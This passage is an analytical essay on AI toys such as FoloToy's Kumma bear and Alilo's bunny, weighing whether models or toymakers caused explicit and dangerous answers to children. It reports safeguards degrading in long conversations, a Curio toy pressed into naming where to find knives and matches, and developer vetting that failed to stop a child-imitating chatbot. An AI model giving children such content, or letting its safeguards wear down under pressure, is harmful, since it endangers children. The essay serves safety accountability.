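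In March 2026, PIRG looked across the market at toymakers' claims about which AI models their toys use. Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG found over 20 toys using OpenAI's models. "Using" is too strong, because toymakers' claims don't establish which models the toys run on, and toymakers have an obvious reason to advertise a famous name. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* describes the finding more carefully, as more than two dozen toys whose marketing mentions models from leading developers.

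Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that at least five toys claimed to use Gemini, although Google told developers not to use its models in products for minors. Either those toymakers were breaking Google's rules or their advertising was false. The larger number of toys that claimed to use OpenAI's models may only reflect how well known ChatGPT is.

The model behind Kumma became harder to identify. The bear was back on sale by 12 December 2025, within a month of PIRG's first report. By March, FoloToy claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. According to Futurism, the claim may be false, FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name, or it may be using one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. It could also have bought access through a reseller. An incident report on Kumma from this period should therefore list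 the model as "unknown".

### What else the toys may share

FoloToy and Alilo are two of China's more than 1,500 AI toy companies. Small toymakers could easily buy the same voice module or copy the same instructions from a supplier's example. PIRG's tests do not show whether these two did, so Kumma and the bunny count as two integrations at most until someone checks.

Comparisons between toys from the same maker need even more caution. In December 2025, NBC News tested five toys, including Miko 3, FoloToy's Sunflower Warmie and Alilo's bunny, and reported the results in *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. The sunflower could share software with Kumma, which FoloToy also makes, so a failure in both would be weak evidence about the model. PIRG and NBC both tested the bunny, so those results count as two tests of one product.

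Some of NBC's findings suggest that the bad answers don't all come from a single family of models. In its 2025 tests, some toys repeated Chinese Communist Party positions, and in 2026 some switched from English to Mandarin without warning. A Chinese model could explain either behavior, but so could a toymaker's instructions. Faulty speech software could also explain the change of language.

The toys also differ in how much of a conversation they remember, which may explain some of the results. Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one prompt to the next, although a separate chat mode remembered a few prompts at a time. When a researcher told the robot his favourite colour in its normal mode and then asked what it was, the robot could not name it. A user therefore had little chance to lead it gradually from a harmless subject to an explicit one. FoloToy could test the effect of memory by limiting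 Kumma to the last few prompts and repeating the long conversations on the same model.

### What the safeguards did

OpenAI had already said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade, which fits Kumma's behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues saw GPT-4o become less restrained in much the same way in ChatGPT. The model could well have contributed to the same pattern in Kumma, but neither piece of evidence shows that rival models are less prone to it.

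FoloToy's own safeguards were clearly weak. Its website didn't claim strong ones, and Kumma didn't seem to use the information about the child that the researchers had entered. But the bear probably had some instruction about talking to children. On Mistral, it called the user "little buddy" while explaining how to strike a match, and on GPT-4o it recommended asking an adult for help when looking for knives. If it did have such an instruction, the instruction changed the tone of the answers more than their content.

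Curio's rocket did better in the same tests. If it was using an OpenAI model for conversation, as its privacy policy suggests, Curio's instructions or filters probably explain much of the difference. But Murray and colleagues mention a New York Times article in which someone got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns by pressing it harder. So Curio's safeguards may be harder to get around but still unreliable.

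Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a further reason not to treat the toys that did better in testing as safe. The nonprofit, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Curio's Grem, Miko 3 and a toy called Bondu, and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. That figure is an average across the three toys. If each supplied a third of the outputs, it could come from one toy that failed 81% of the time and two that never failed. The questions also differed from PIRG's, so comparing the 27% with Kumma's results wouldn't show which toy was worse.

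PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, including Kumma. This time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Much of the problem had evidently been fixed, perhaps because FoloToy improved its filters, changed the model or did both. If Kumma still used GPT-4o, the improvement would be strong evidence that a toymaker can prevent the failure. Since the model is unknown, the result shows only that a talking teddy bear can avoid behaving as Kumma did in 2025.

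Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out "a rigorous and detailed review". A year later its bunny failed again, and so did a stuffed panda from GoLabs. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued. Daily Voice does not name the model used by either toy in these tests, so the panda cannot count as a third failure on OpenAI's models. It may run on a rival's model, in which case its failure would point to a problem with long conversations in general.

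### Who should have prevented it

PIRG blames AI developers for selling toymakers access to models that the developers themselves do not consider suitable for children. OpenAI confirmed to Murray and colleagues that it does not allow children under 13 to use its services, yet toymakers were using its models in products for three-year-olds. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, said in 2026 that some developers "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe". PIRG's president, Park (2026), also objected to letting AI companies "outsource something as important as child safety".

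To test how AI companies vet developers, PIRG applied for developer access itself. OpenAI, Google and xAI let it sign up without seriously checking whether it planned a product for children, NBC News reported. Anthropic did ask about products for minors. PIRG then used the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to build a chatbot that imitated a child's teddy bear, so Anthropic's question did not prevent this.

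OpenAI responds that its usage rules bind every developer that uses its API. The rules require companies to "keep minors safe" and forbid exposing children to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also told PIRG that it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. On this view, FoloToy lost its access because it broke a clear rule.

The suspension shows that OpenAI was willing to enforce the rule, at least after bad publicity. But OPB's article appeared only a week after PIRG's report, which suggests that the report, rather than OpenAI's monitoring, prompted the suspension. Murray and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether toymakers have to use the detection tools. A rule that applies to everyone helps OpenAI punish a careless toymaker, but it protects a child only if somebody checks the toy before the child uses it.

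Toymakers can't reasonably leave the whole job to developers either. They know the user may be five years old, and they decide how much the toy remembers, which subjects it avoids and when it ends a conversation. Curio accepted some of this responsibility when it said, in response to Common Sense Media's findings, that "deploying AI for children carries a heightened responsibility", according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). In March 2026, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the toy companies' marketing, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026).

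Amazon has since removed toys from eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Contixo, Curio and Miko, after more than 150 organisations and experts asked it and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) attributes the list of brands to the advocacy group Fairplay and reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. A removal does not confirm that a toy failed as Kumma did, because the list includes brands whose toys refused to answer most of PIRG's questions in 2025.

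### Verdict

GPT-4o very probably wrote Kumma's explicit answers, and its weakness in long conversations probably contributed to them. The evidence doesn't establish a defect specific to GPT-4o or to OpenAI's models. To establish one, someone would need to repeat the long conversations with Mistral in the same bear and find that the answers stayed within limits. We also can't yet say the toy inherited the failure from the model, because PIRG's published results don't include the same conversations with GPT-4o outside the toy. The bunny adds little to the case against OpenAI until someone confirms which model it uses.

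The case against the toymakers is stronger, but it isn't proof. FoloToy sold Kumma, a bear for children, with poor safeguards, and Alilo's bunny failed again a year after the company had promised a review. Curio's rocket and Miko 3 did better on the same questions, and Kumma later improved. The toymakers' choices probably mattered a lot, but differences between unidentified models could explain part of each contrast.

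The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the model was built for general use and the toy let long conversations continue without an effective check. This explanation deserves at most moderate confidence because no test has changed the model and the safeguards separately.
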